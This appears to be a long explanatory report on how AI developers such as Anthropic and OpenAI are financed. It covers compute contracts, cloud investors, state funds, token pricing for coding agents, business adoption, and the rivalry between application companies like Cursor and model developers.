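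Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is less binding. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, and up to $120.5 billion in all, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could cancel to cut costs in a downturn, but SpaceXAI, a rival developer, could also cancel to take back chips that Anthropic needs for training.

When computing costs are fixed, changes in demand have a larger effect on a developer's finances. Anthropic's computing costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent of revenue a year later. Zinner notes that the company attributes this to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already reserved. If sales drop, that capacity will take up a larger share of revenue. Anthropic has tried to pass some of this risk to customers by offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign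 multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend.

Anthropic has a strong reason to build models that businesses will soon pay for, because it has already ordered the computing power and no other group of customers spends nearly enough to cover the cost.

### The cloud companies and the charge of circular financing

Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, supply its computing, resell its models and compete with it. When a bank buys Anthropic's models through Google's cloud, for example, Google keeps a fee and passes the rest of the payment to Anthropic, which pays Google for computing. If the sale helps raise Anthropic's valuation, Google's stake also gains value. Google also competes for the bank's business with its own Gemini models. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, calls the large cloud companies "huge winners" because they collect money from Anthropic's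 business in several ways.

This arrangement can be criticized as circular. For example, a cloud company could invest $10 billion in a developer that then spends the money on the cloud company's computing. The cloud company would report $10 billion of sales, and both businesses would appear to be growing, even though no outside customer had bought anything. If most AI spending worked like this, the apparent demand behind the next model would largely be the suppliers' own money coming back to them.

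Anthropic's figures don't support the strong version of the charge that Google and Amazon fund their own sales to the company. In the spring of 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon about $5 billion, according to Zinner. Those purchases made up about 14 per cent of the $110.8 billion Anthropic raised in the first half of the year. Google and Amazon have also offered up to $35 billion more. Even if Anthropic takes all of it, the $50 billion total would cover only 22 per cent of the minimum it has to spend with the two companies. Older investments and loans would raise that share somewhat, but most of the money has to come from elsewhere.

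The cloud companies' own purchases of Anthropic's models could also inflate its sales. But Anthropic's five largest customers together supplied about a quarter of its revenue, so even if all three cloud companies were among them, the remaining three quarters came from other customers.

Some deals are more circular, with the supplier financing its own customer. Amazon's further financing arrives in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements, so Amazon in effect lends Anthropic money to buy more from Amazon. Broadcom leases computing equipment to Anthropic and also provides a line of financing specifically for the rent. Sellers of aircraft and farm machinery have long financed their buyers in similar ways. The practice is sound as long as the buyer eventually earns enough from its own customers to pay.

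The charge fits OpenAI in 2025 better. The payments to Microsoft that Cape Fear Advisors reports made up close to half of OpenAI's costs and exceeded what its customers paid that year, so investors' money must have covered part of them. Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Nvidia, whose chips run most of the industry's models, helped fund its $122 billion round. OpenAI's sales to customers were still real demand, though much smaller than its spending.

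The larger danger in these arrangements is that several sources of money could fail together. If Anthropic's sales fell, Google could defer its financing when Anthropic most needed cash. Anthropic might then struggle to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which would have built data centres partly for its use. A fall in business demand could cut the money for training by much more than the lost sales.

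### Money from state investment funds

Some of the investors are governments. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. The Qatar Investment Authority took part in Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. MGX, a technology investor backed by Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024.

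The companies announced who took part in these rounds but not how much each fund paid, so outsiders can only estimate an upper limit on the funds' contribution. The two Anthropic rounds raised $43 billion, about 30 per cent of the $141 billion the company had raised by mid-2026. Private investors supplied part of that money, so GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority must have contributed less than that share through those rounds. They may have bought more shares at other times.

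A state fund invests public money, but its investment doesn't usually represent government demand for AI. A fund that buys Anthropic shares for profit has the same interest as a private pension fund in Anthropic selling as much as possible at a good margin. Businesses are the largest buyers, so the fund's money strengthens the influence of business demand. The fund also gets little direct control, because Anthropic's founders keep a majority of the ordinary votes.

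A government fund's investment would count as public demand if the fund attached conditions about the technology, even if no ministry bought a subscription. For example, the fund might invest only if the developer trained its next model to work well in Arabic or built a data centre in the fund's home country.

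## How use inside business workflows creates demand

Investors expect Anthropic's sales to keep multiplying, which can happen only if businesses hand much more of their work to models. Businesses do this one workflow at a time. A workflow is a repeated sequence of steps, such as checking an invoice, answering a complaint or repairing a fault in software. Software repair is the best documented of these, and even a small repair can use a great many tokens.

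### One software fault, from report to accepted repair

*TokenCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting token use, traces a real repair to xarray, a free Python library for scientific data. One of the library's functions changed data it should have left alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked on the fault as an agent, meaning a surrounding program let it search the code, edit files and run commands. The repair took 130 seconds and 21 calls to the model.

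A call is one request and one reply. In the first call, the program sends the model the fault report and some instructions. The model replies with an action, such as a search of the code. The program carries out the action and sends the result in the next call, along with all the earlier text, because the model keeps no memory between calls. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cutting the cost of coding agents, points out that token use therefore grows with both the number of calls and the amount of text repeated in each.

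GPT-5.4 edited the faulty code in call 12. By then it had used 109,011 tokens, or about 9,000 per call. The nine remaining calls used 134,360 tokens, or about 15,000 each, because the conversation had become longer. More than half of the tokens came after the edit, while the agent was checking its work. One of its attempts to reproduce the fault failed because NumPy, another library, no longer had a feature the code needed.

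Editing is a minority of the work in larger samples too. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 four times on each of 500 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used about 30 per cent of its calls to explore the code, 34 per cent to edit and debug, 17 per cent to test, and the rest to plan and tidy up.

After the agent finishes a repair, the company still has to accept it. Typically the change goes into a pull request, a proposal to alter the shared code, which a colleague reads before merging. Keeping up with this review has become harder. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

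The developer bills for every call, whether or not anyone accepts the result. Failed attempts also tend to be longer. In tests of four coding agents, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones. Suppose a successful run costs $10 and a failed one $20. Ten attempts with three failures then cost $130, or about $19 for each fault the agent repaired. Fifteen minutes of review by a programmer who costs $80 an hour adds $20, which is more than the model's bill.

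### From tasks to spending

A customer's spending on a model follows from three quantities:

spending = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Developers charge different prices for different kinds of token, so customers have to calculate the cost of each kind separately and add them up. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's strongest generally available model, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Resending text that the model has recently processed costs only $0.20 per million tokens, because Anthropic keeps the processed version in a cache.

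The table applies these prices to two hypothetical examples, a short chat question and a long agent task. The agent makes 200 calls. Its conversation grows steadily to 300,000 tokens, so an average call repeats about 150,000 tokens. The model writes a third of the 300,000. The calculation leaves out any surcharge for storing text in the cache.

| Type of token | Chat question | Cost | Agent task | Cost |
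|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1,000 | $0.008 | 300,000 | $2.40 |
| Repeated input | 0 | $0 | 30,000,000 | $6.00 |
| Output | 500 | $0.020 | 100,000 | $4.00 |
| Total | 1,500 | $0.028 | 30,400,000 | $12.40 |

The agent task uses about 20,000 times as many tokens as the question but costs only about 440 times as much, because nearly all of its tokens are repeated input billed at a discount. At the full input price, it would cost about $246. This example is longer than most agent tasks, but the gap between agents and chat is also large in practice. Bai and colleagues found that an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens on a coding task as a typical conversation about code.

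Small differences in price can matter more than the headline rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same $8 and $40, but repeated input costs $0.40 per million, according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The same agent task would cost $18.40 on Astra if the two models used equal numbers of tokens, but they may not. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 on the same problems. Developers now also compete on token use, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

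Customers find it hard to predict how many tokens a task will use. In the same experiments, the most expensive of four runs on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Human estimates of difficulty helped only a little. About 7 per cent of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models also underestimated how many tokens they would need. A developer that charged a fixed price per repair would bear this risk itself, which helps explain why businesses mostly pay by use.

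### Why a few businesses outspend millions of subscribers

A person who asks a chatbot 20 short questions a day uses about 56 cents' worth of tokens at Fable 5.2's prices. Reading and typing speed limit how much more that person can ask. Agents don't have this limit, since they can work overnight and several can work at once. Anthropic's cost guide for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists an average cost to businesses of about $13 per programmer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month. Teams of agents can use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session.

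A bank that paid $200 a month for each of its 5,000 programmers would spend $12 million a year, as much as 50,000 Claude Pro subscribers paying $20 a month. Fried reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year and that 250 pay at least $10 million. Those 250 alone must therefore pay at least $2.5 billion a year, equal to more than ten million Pro subscriptions.

The way customers are billed widens this gap. Anthropic limits how much a Pro subscriber can use in each five-hour period and each week, whereas a business that pays by the token can keep going until it reaches a limit it has usually set itself.

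Programmers' use has also grown. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, a 2025 version of the guide, gave an average of $6 per programmer per day, less than half the current figure. The comparison covers only businesses that had already chosen Claude Code, and newer customers may differ from earlier ones.

The gap in use between OpenAI's heaviest business customers and its typical ones widened sharply in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top tenth with those in the middle. The top group produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user in January and 8.3 times as many in June. Ranking customers this way guarantees a gap, but it doesn't make the gap grow. Heavy users of agents apparently increased their use faster than companies that still mainly used chat.

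However, token counts can exaggerate or hide differences in spending. According to OpenAI figures in Tech Edition's *Enterprise AI adoption accelerates as organisations deepen workflow integration*, nearly 200 organisations had each processed a trillion tokens through OpenAI's API in 2025. At Fable 5.2's prices, a trillion tokens would cost $200,000 if they were all repeated input and $40 million if they were all output.

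### Why software development came first

Programmers started using AI agents before lawyers or accountants did, partly because code is text. A language model can read a bug report, write the fix and operate most of a programmer's tools using only text. Nurses and electricians, by contrast, do much of their work with their hands.

Software is also easy to check. If an agent's repair breaks something, an automatic test often reveals it within seconds, and the agent can try again before a person looks at the result. A mistake in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties go to court years later. OpenAI says software moved first partly because it is easy to check and partly because a company's existing code provides clear context.

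Programmers are expensive, so a coding agent pays for itself even if it saves them only a little time. If a programmer costs an employer $80 an hour, a $200 monthly bill is worth paying when the agent saves two and a half hours of work a month. Programmers can also install the software themselves, try it on a spare afternoon and ask their employer to pay later, whereas a hospital has to settle who may see patients' records before a doctor can start using a similar tool.

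OpenAI adds another reason from the seller's side, that progress in coding helps speed up AI research. Developers would have wanted models that write code well even without outside customers, so early sales to programmers are compatible with both demand pull and technology push.

Other occupations are now catching up from a much lower base. Between February and June 2026, the number of people using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, each week grew 108-fold in business customers' legal departments and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. A legal department that went from two users to 216 would show the same growth, so these multiples are weak evidence of how much revenue lawyers' use generates.

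### What businesses use models for

Anthropic (2026) examined what people produced with Claude in spring 2026 for the June edition of its Economic Index. It sampled conversations continuously and used a model to classify them without people reading the text. Among work conversations, 20 per cent produced a document or report, 9 per cent an explanation, 7 per cent a draft email and 6 per cent an analysis or summary.

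Those shares cover Claude's chat product and Cowork, an agent for office work, but not Claude Code. They also include individuals who pay for their own accounts or use Claude for free. The results are therefore a good guide to what people ask a chatbot for at work, but not to what Anthropic's largest customers buy.

OpenAI's data come only from its business customers. Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT in an automatic classification of more than ten million messages. Coding and operating other software made up nearly 75 per cent of messages to agents. In June, the agent Codex produced 64 per cent of the output tokens these customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined. Its share of all tokens was probably higher, because agents read far more text than chatbots do for each token they write.

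OpenAI's working paper on the same subject counts people instead of messages. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that more than half of active users used ChatGPT for documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Large shares also used it for research, planning and data analysis. Writing is thus more common among employees, but agents that write and run code use most of the tokens.

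Higher-paid work also tends to use more tokens. Anthropic matched each work conversation in chat or Cowork to the occupation that usually does such a task. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. Building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation took about a fifth as many. Pharmacists are an exception, as conversations matched to them used about a twentieth as many tokens as those matched to statistical assistants, who earn much less. Still, an AI developer paid by the token will generally earn more from a marketing plan than from a short answer to a clerk.

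### How far adoption has gone

Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that Fortune reported on in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is more than 60 per cent. Because the survey counts businesses, most of which are small, it may understate how many people work for a company that uses AI.

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent said they used it daily. Even companies that have adopted AI may use it narrowly. TechInformed cites a nationally representative American survey in which nearly 60 per cent of the firms using AI in a business function used it in only one to three functions.

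Although AI adoption has spread, the share of companies reporting some effect of AI on operating profit has stayed at 37 per cent, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August. The answers rest on managers' judgement of AI's contribution, which few companies can isolate in their accounts.

Software output is a more direct measure, though it depends on what researchers count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) tracked 802 programmers at a company whose management had ordered staff to double output with AI. Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The increase was just as large among the 246 people active in both periods, so new hires do not explain it. Programmers who used AI more gained more, and the share of changes that colleagues later reversed did not rise.

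However, the company set its target in pull requests, and a programmer told to double them can split one change into two. More code also meant more checking: review took roughly a tenth longer after a programmer adopted AI, and the number of comments per review rose after management ordered the doubling.

In a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 (*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Downloads did not rise to match. Much of the additional code was evidently held up in later steps such as review and testing, or went into software that few people wanted.

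AI developers charge for writing code, which is the step that grew most. A business pays for the tokens an agent uses to write code whether or not customers download the product, so its AI bill can rise much faster than the value of what it sells.

### Proven value or experiment

Business spending on AI could be a well-founded purchase of useful work or a large, temporary trial. Fortune (2026) reported in August that an OpenAI working paper found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee, which suggests a trial. The finding is more credible because it goes against the interests of OpenAI, which employs three of the five authors and paid the other two. McKinsey's flat 37 per cent is also evidence of a trial, as is the fact that managers are ordering staff to use AI before anyone knows what it returns.

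AI is also cheap enough for a large company to buy without proof that it works. Anthropic's Fortune 500 customers spend less than 0.1% of their expenses on it. A finance director can leave that spending alone for a year or two while departments find out what works, and then cut it quickly.

Companies spend so little on AI models that a lack of visible profits is weak evidence against the models' value. Suppose a company spends 0.1 per cent of its expenses on a model and saves five times that amount. The saving is half a per cent of its expenses, which ordinary changes in wages or exchange rates can easily hide. A study of revenue per employee would probably find no effect, even if every purchase had been worthwhile.

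Customers' spending suggests that many of them have found the tools valuable. Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold in a year, though many could have stopped at any time. A trial, by contrast, usually has a fixed budget and an end date. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's own employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted its tools, but these employees know the tools unusually well and the company has an interest in the result. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, 86 per cent said they worked faster, but people who had gained nothing would mostly have stopped using Claude and so would not have been in the sample.

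Comparisons between companies do not settle whether use inside workflows creates demand, either. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the American public companies that bought its business product had more assets, staff and research spending than those that did not. Large, research-heavy companies may simply be the first to buy new technology.

The proven part of this spending is probably largest in software, where programmers have used agents for longest and researchers can measure at least some of the output. In law, sales and recruiting, where use multiplied within a few months, much of the spending must still be experimental. Both kinds of spending help fund the next model this year, but in a recession companies would cut the experimental kind first.

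### What keeps a customer, and what lets it leave

A business that only sends questions through an API can change supplier fairly easily, because its programmers just point the software at another model, adjust the instructions and test the results. Switching becomes harder once an agent works inside the company's systems. A sales agent, for example, may need access to customer records, written instructions on how the company prepares a proposal, and rules about which messages a person must approve. If the company changes supplier, its staff have to rebuild and recheck some of this.

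Plugins connect an agent to company data and give it instructions for particular tasks. OpenAI reports that 21 per cent of active users at its most intensive business customers use them each week, compared with 9 per cent at typical ones. According to an earlier OpenAI report cited by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, only one in four enterprises had given OpenAI secure access to data inside their core tools. Most were therefore not yet deeply tied to OpenAI.

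Rules on data can keep a customer from switching suppliers or from buying the strongest model. By default, Anthropic keeps what customers send to its Fable models for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. A bank or law firm that cannot leave records with a supplier needs a special arrangement, which Anthropic offers to eligible customers. Anthropic also charges 10 per cent more to process requests only in the United States. Once a company's lawyers have approved one supplier's data terms, a rival must pass the same review before it can sell to that company.

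Anthropic's discounts for committed spending also discourage customers from switching. A customer that has committed to spending $5 million a year saves little by moving half its work to another provider partway through the year.

McEachran (2026) warns in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that relying on one supplier has its own risks. Anthropic apologised to customers after Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for a period. A company whose agents could run only on that model would have had to stop work. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds sell both Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lets many businesses keep several models ready without opening an account with a new supplier. Some also send all requests through a gateway, a program that passes each one to a chosen model and records the cost.

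A business that uses several models can reserve the most capable ones for work that needs them. IntuitionLabs' *Claude pricing* lists Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for shorter requests, an eightieth of Fable 5.2's prices. A company that sorts a million routine emails has little reason to pay for Fable. Growing use of AI therefore supports frontier development only to the extent that customers keep finding tasks for which the best model is worth its higher price.

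## How an application industry grew after ChatGPT

Many people who use a frontier model never deal with its developer. They pay an application company, which pays to use a model through an API and builds a product around it, such as a code editor or a tool for drafting contracts. Hardly any such companies existed in 2020. By 2026 the largest were important customers of the developers, and some also competed with them.

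### From GPT-3 to agents

OpenAI made these companies possible in June 2020, when it began to sell access to GPT-3, its language model at the time. A start-up could send the model text and get text back without training a model itself. But OpenAI kept a waiting list until late 2021, and tokens were expensive. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) gives a price of $60 per million tokens for GPT-3's level of performance in 2021. Early applications mostly wrote short texts, such as advertisements, that needed few tokens and that a person could quickly discard if they were bad.

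GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, previewed Copilot in June 2021 and began charging individuals $10 a month for it a year later. Copilot worked inside the editor programmers already used and suggested the next few lines of code as they typed. Its sales were early evidence that people would pay a monthly fee for a model built into their existing software.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, ran on a model closely related to ones that OpenAI already sold access to through an API. The main novelty was the chat window, which let people try a model without writing code. Managers who had never heard of an API could see what a model did, and many began asking for one in their own products.

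In March 2023 OpenAI put the model behind ChatGPT on its API at $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of its earlier models of that generation. A 500-token reply now cost a tenth of a cent, so a company could offer answers for free or include them in a cheap subscription. Snap and Instacart were among the first to do so.

OpenAI also tried to bring other companies' applications into ChatGPT. Plugins, announced the same month, let the chatbot search for flights or book a table through a partner's service. But users had to choose their plugins before starting a conversation, and most users already had an app for booking a table. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told a group of developers that companies had wanted ChatGPT in their apps more than their apps in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed plugins in April 2024.

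OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024 as a catalogue of customised versions of ChatGPT, which anyone could make by writing instructions and uploading files. Users had already made more than three million of them before the store opened. A version made in an afternoon could be copied just as quickly, and its maker could not set a price. OpenAI shared revenue with only a small group of American makers, so few people had a reason to turn a good idea into a product and maintain it.

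Coding tools did much better. According to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, four MIT classmates founded Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, in 2022. They built Cursor on VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, so programmers could switch to it without learning a new tool. Cursor could read a whole project and change several files at once, which became much more useful as models improved in 2024. Sacra reports that Cursor's annualised revenue doubled about every two months as it grew from $1 million to $500 million. Unlike the maker of a plugin, Anysphere billed its own customers and could choose among models from several developers.

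An application also needs access to its customers' data. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a common way to provide it. A company writes a small program, called a server, that lists what its database or tool can do. Any application that supports the protocol can read the list, request an action and pass the result to its model. Connecting 20 applications to 50 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors without a shared protocol, but with one it takes 50 servers and a change to each application. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025.

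Agents made these connections more valuable because they can act on the data they find. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex. In October 2025 OpenAI tried applications inside ChatGPT again, this time using Anthropic's protocol. Users could edit a Canva design or look at houses on Zillow within the conversation, and ChatGPT could suggest an application itself. In 2026 Anthropic added Cowork, a product for office work, and so began competing with application companies outside programming.

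### What an application company earns

Many application companies charge a fixed subscription but pay for their models by the token, so their profit depends on how much each subscriber uses the product. The table shows one month's accounts for a hypothetical coding tool, before and after a fall in token prices. The tool has 10,000 subscribers, who each pay $20 a month and give it 60 tasks in that time.

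| | At the start | Price halves, same use | Price halves, tasks use four times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription income | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Tokens per task | 500,000 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Token bill | $150,000 | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| Hosting and payment fees | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Gross profit | $30,000 | $105,000 | –$120,000 |
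| Gross margin | 15% | 52.5% | –60% |

Cheaper tokens help the company only if subscribers go on using its product as before. If it replaces simple suggestions with an agent, a task may take four times as many tokens, in which case the company loses $12 a month on each subscriber. It could refuse to offer the agent, but subscribers might then leave for a rival that offers one. Otherwise, it has to raise the price, limit use or send easy tasks to a cheaper model.

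The margin on a subscription can be thin. Cursor's most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month and includes $400 of model use, according to Amplifying, which tracks AI coding companies. If Anysphere, Cursor's maker, paid list prices, it would lose money on anyone who used more than half of the allowance. It can sell the plan because some subscribers use little of their allowance, large buyers of model use can negotiate discounts, and its own models cost it less to run.

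Software companies usually have a gross margin of 70 to 80 per cent, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, reported that Cursor's gross margin was negative. Ding, in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, puts it at minus 23 per cent, so Cursor spent $1.23 on serving customers for each dollar they paid. Ding's sources say the margin had been slightly positive for at least a year before that. Sacra estimates that it was slightly positive again by April 2026, because Cursor was using its own models more and sending more requests to cheap models.

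Falling token prices are good for an application company that sells fixed subscriptions, but not for the developer that supplies its model. *AI交易裂缝扩大* (许超, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, describes payment data from more than 70,000 American businesses that use Ramp. These businesses' spending on tokens barely grew in August and September 2026, although they used more of them.

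### Thousands of users, one customer

The hypothetical coding tool would start out paying its model supplier $1.8 million a year, or $15 a month for each of its 10,000 subscribers. That would place it among the roughly 2,000 customers that pay Anthropic at least $1 million. The supplier doesn't have to find those subscribers, bill them or answer their complaints.

Real application companies gather demand on a much larger scale. More than 50,000 engineering teams use Cursor, and Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue rose from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $4 billion in May 2026. A large part of that revenue went to model suppliers. A company like Cursor can route requests to any of several models, so it can move all those teams' work to another supplier with one change to its software. A model developer that wants to keep the business has to satisfy both the people who use the product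 and the application company's engineers, who test new models closely.

Two unnamed customers each supplied 12 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $550 million, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, 程浅's (2026) 凤凰网 report on the company's prospectus. Some investors have guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. No customer supplied as large a share in 2026, so Anthropic became less dependent on its largest buyers.

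Amplifying repeats a report that Cursor once supplied 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. This can't be right for 2025, because even if Cursor had paid Anthropic all the revenue it was earning at the end of that year, it would have supplied only about 13 per cent of Anthropic's $9 billion run rate.

Application companies can also turn investors' money into apparent demand. Coatue helped lead a $2.3 billion funding round for Anysphere, which makes Cursor, in November 2025, three months before it helped lead one for Anthropic. 许超 points out that Anysphere could spend Coatue's money on Claude and so raise the value of Coatue's stake in Anthropic. The effect must be small, because even if Anysphere had spent the entire $2.3 billion on Claude in the first nine months of 2026, it would have supplied only 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for that period.

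### The theory of general-purpose technologies

Long before ChatGPT, economists had a theory of how a basic technology and its applications improve each other. In *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper published in a journal in 1995, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg studied technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Many industries use such a technology, it keeps improving, and each improvement makes its users' research more worthwhile. In a steam-powered factory, for instance, machines had to stand where belts and shafts could reach them. Electric motors let owners put machines wherever the work required, and factories gained more from redesigning their floors than from cheaper power.

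In the model, *z* is the quality of the basic technology, *w* is its price and *T* is the quality of an application. An application company chooses *T* to maximise its earnings minus its research costs:

π(*w*, *z*, *T*) − *C*(*T*)

The central assumption is that ∂²π/∂*z*∂*T* > 0, meaning that a better basic technology raises the return on improving the application. The company therefore invests more in its application when *z* rises. Better applications increase demand for the basic technology, so its producer has more reason to raise *z*. New industries also start to use the technology as it gets better or cheaper, which fits what happened after OpenAI's price cut in March 2023.

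Both sides still invest too little, because each pays the full cost of its own effort and receives half of the benefit. Suppose a developer and an application company put in efforts *x* and *y*, and their product earns 6*x* + 6*y* + *xy* million dollars, which they split equally. The term *xy* is the extra value of combining a good model with a good application. Effort costs the developer *x*² million dollars and the application company *y*² million. If each considers only its own profit, both choose an effort of 2 and make $10 million each. If they could agree to maximise their joint profit, both would choose 6 and make $18 million each.

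No price for the basic technology both funds research and gives application companies the right incentive. A price equal to the cost of production leaves the producer nothing for research, and any higher price discourages applications. Application companies also depend on one another's purchases. If legal software companies buy enough tokens to justify a better model, accounting software companies get it too, so each industry would prefer that the others pay for it.

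Bresnahan and Trajtenberg add that the two sides invest more when they can foresee each other's next step. Their example is Intel, which told computer makers roughly what its next chip would do so they could start designing computers for it. An AI application company often lacks that information. It may spend six months working around a model's poor memory and then find that the next model doesn't have that problem.

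A large buyer that wants better performance than is available can start the cycle. The US Defense Department, IBM and the Bell System telephone company did this for electronics in the 1950s and 1960s. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call it a coincidence that one of these buyers was a government body. In their theory, a buyer, public or private, advances the technology by paying for quality that others can use later. Coding applications have probably done this for language models, since programmers want the best model available and will pay for it.

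In the model, the producer only sells the basic technology, but an AI developer can also enter its customers' markets. A developer that builds its own application keeps the whole return on both the technology and the application, which removes one cause of underinvestment. But other application companies may then invest less, for fear that the developer will copy whatever works.

### Cursor and Claude Code

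Cursor's relationship with Anthropic is a well-documented case of this. Before Anthropic released Claude Code, its executives privately told Cursor's leaders that the product was more a research effort than a major commercial push, according to an unnamed source in *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (2026). By February 2026, Claude Code had a run rate of $2.5 billion, about half a billion dollars more than Cursor's. Anthropic's executives may have meant what they said, since few people expected the product to grow so quickly, but Cursor had planned its business around a mistaken idea of what its supplier would do.

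Anthropic had also shown that it could withdraw its models when it cut off Windsurf, another coding start-up, which OpenAI was in talks to buy. Anthropic had an understandable reason not to supply a company that its main rival might soon own, but the decision showed other application companies that they could lose access to Claude even if they paid for it.

Price put further pressure on Cursor. Forbes estimated that a subscriber to Anthropic's $200 Claude Code plan could use up to $5,000 of computing a month, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. That figure may value the tokens at API prices, which are well above what they cost Anthropic. Anthropic's serving costs averaged 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a programmer who used $1,000 of tokens at API prices would cost Anthropic about $150 and still be profitable on a $200 plan. Cursor would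 have to pay Anthropic up to $1,000 for the same tokens, so it could not match the price without a large loss. Ding blames Cursor's negative margin partly on Claude Code's low prices.

Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that many companies switched to Claude Code between the end of 2025 and early 2026, often from Cursor and GitHub Copilot. An investor in Cursor told Fortune in March that several start-ups in his portfolio were leaving Cursor.

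Many individual programmers paid for both, however. YipitData's *Cursor Cancelers’ Direct Claude Subscription Rate Rose 11.3 Points* uses emailed receipts from American consumers. Among 324 people who cancelled Cursor, the share with a direct Claude subscription rose from 19 per cent in spring 2025 to 54 per cent a year later. Among 1,125 who kept Cursor, it rose from 26 to 50 per cent. Most of the rise was therefore unrelated to leaving Cursor, although the larger increase among those who cancelled suggests that some replaced it with Claude. The receipts probably miss most accounts that employers pay for, which bring Cursor more revenue.

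Cursor responded by training its own models. It held what one employee called an emergency meeting on 5 January 2026, and Amplifying describes a push for in-house models that month. The Decoder reports that about 20 researchers worked on Cursor's Composer models, training Chinese models further on the company's own data. Composer 1.5 became the second most popular model on Cursor and cost the company much less than Anthropic's large models.

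Training a frontier model takes far more computing than an application company can usually afford. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, as Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. Fortune reported the same month that Cursor was training a model from scratch on 10 to 20 times more computing than it had ever used. When the purchase closed in August, Cursor (2026) said SpaceX's chips would let it offer stronger models at lower cost, and cited Grok 4.6, which the two companies had just released.

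The conflict made Cursor, a large buyer of frontier models, part of a developer. This is awkward for Anthropic, because SpaceX now owns one of its main rivals in coding and also rents Anthropic a large amount of computing power. Anthropic's revenue suggests that it gained more direct customers than it lost. Smaller application companies that rent their models have less protection than Cursor had, because few could train a good model or find a buyer with its own data centres.

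### Who gets the revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI earned 89 per cent of leading AI start-ups' revenue in the spring of 2026, according to an analysis by The Information, a technology news publisher. MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026) dates the analysis to May and reports that the share had risen by 4.5 percentage points in six months. Some readers took the figure to mean that models are worth much more than the applications built on them.

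The analysis covers 34 start-ups with combined annualised revenue of nearly $80 billion. It leaves out companies that rent out AI chips and public companies, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. It therefore excludes Google's Gemini, the AI features of firms such as Salesforce, and Microsoft's Copilot products, which had brought in at least $6 billion. Many businesses buy AI applications from large software companies they already use, so the analysis misses a good part of the application industry.

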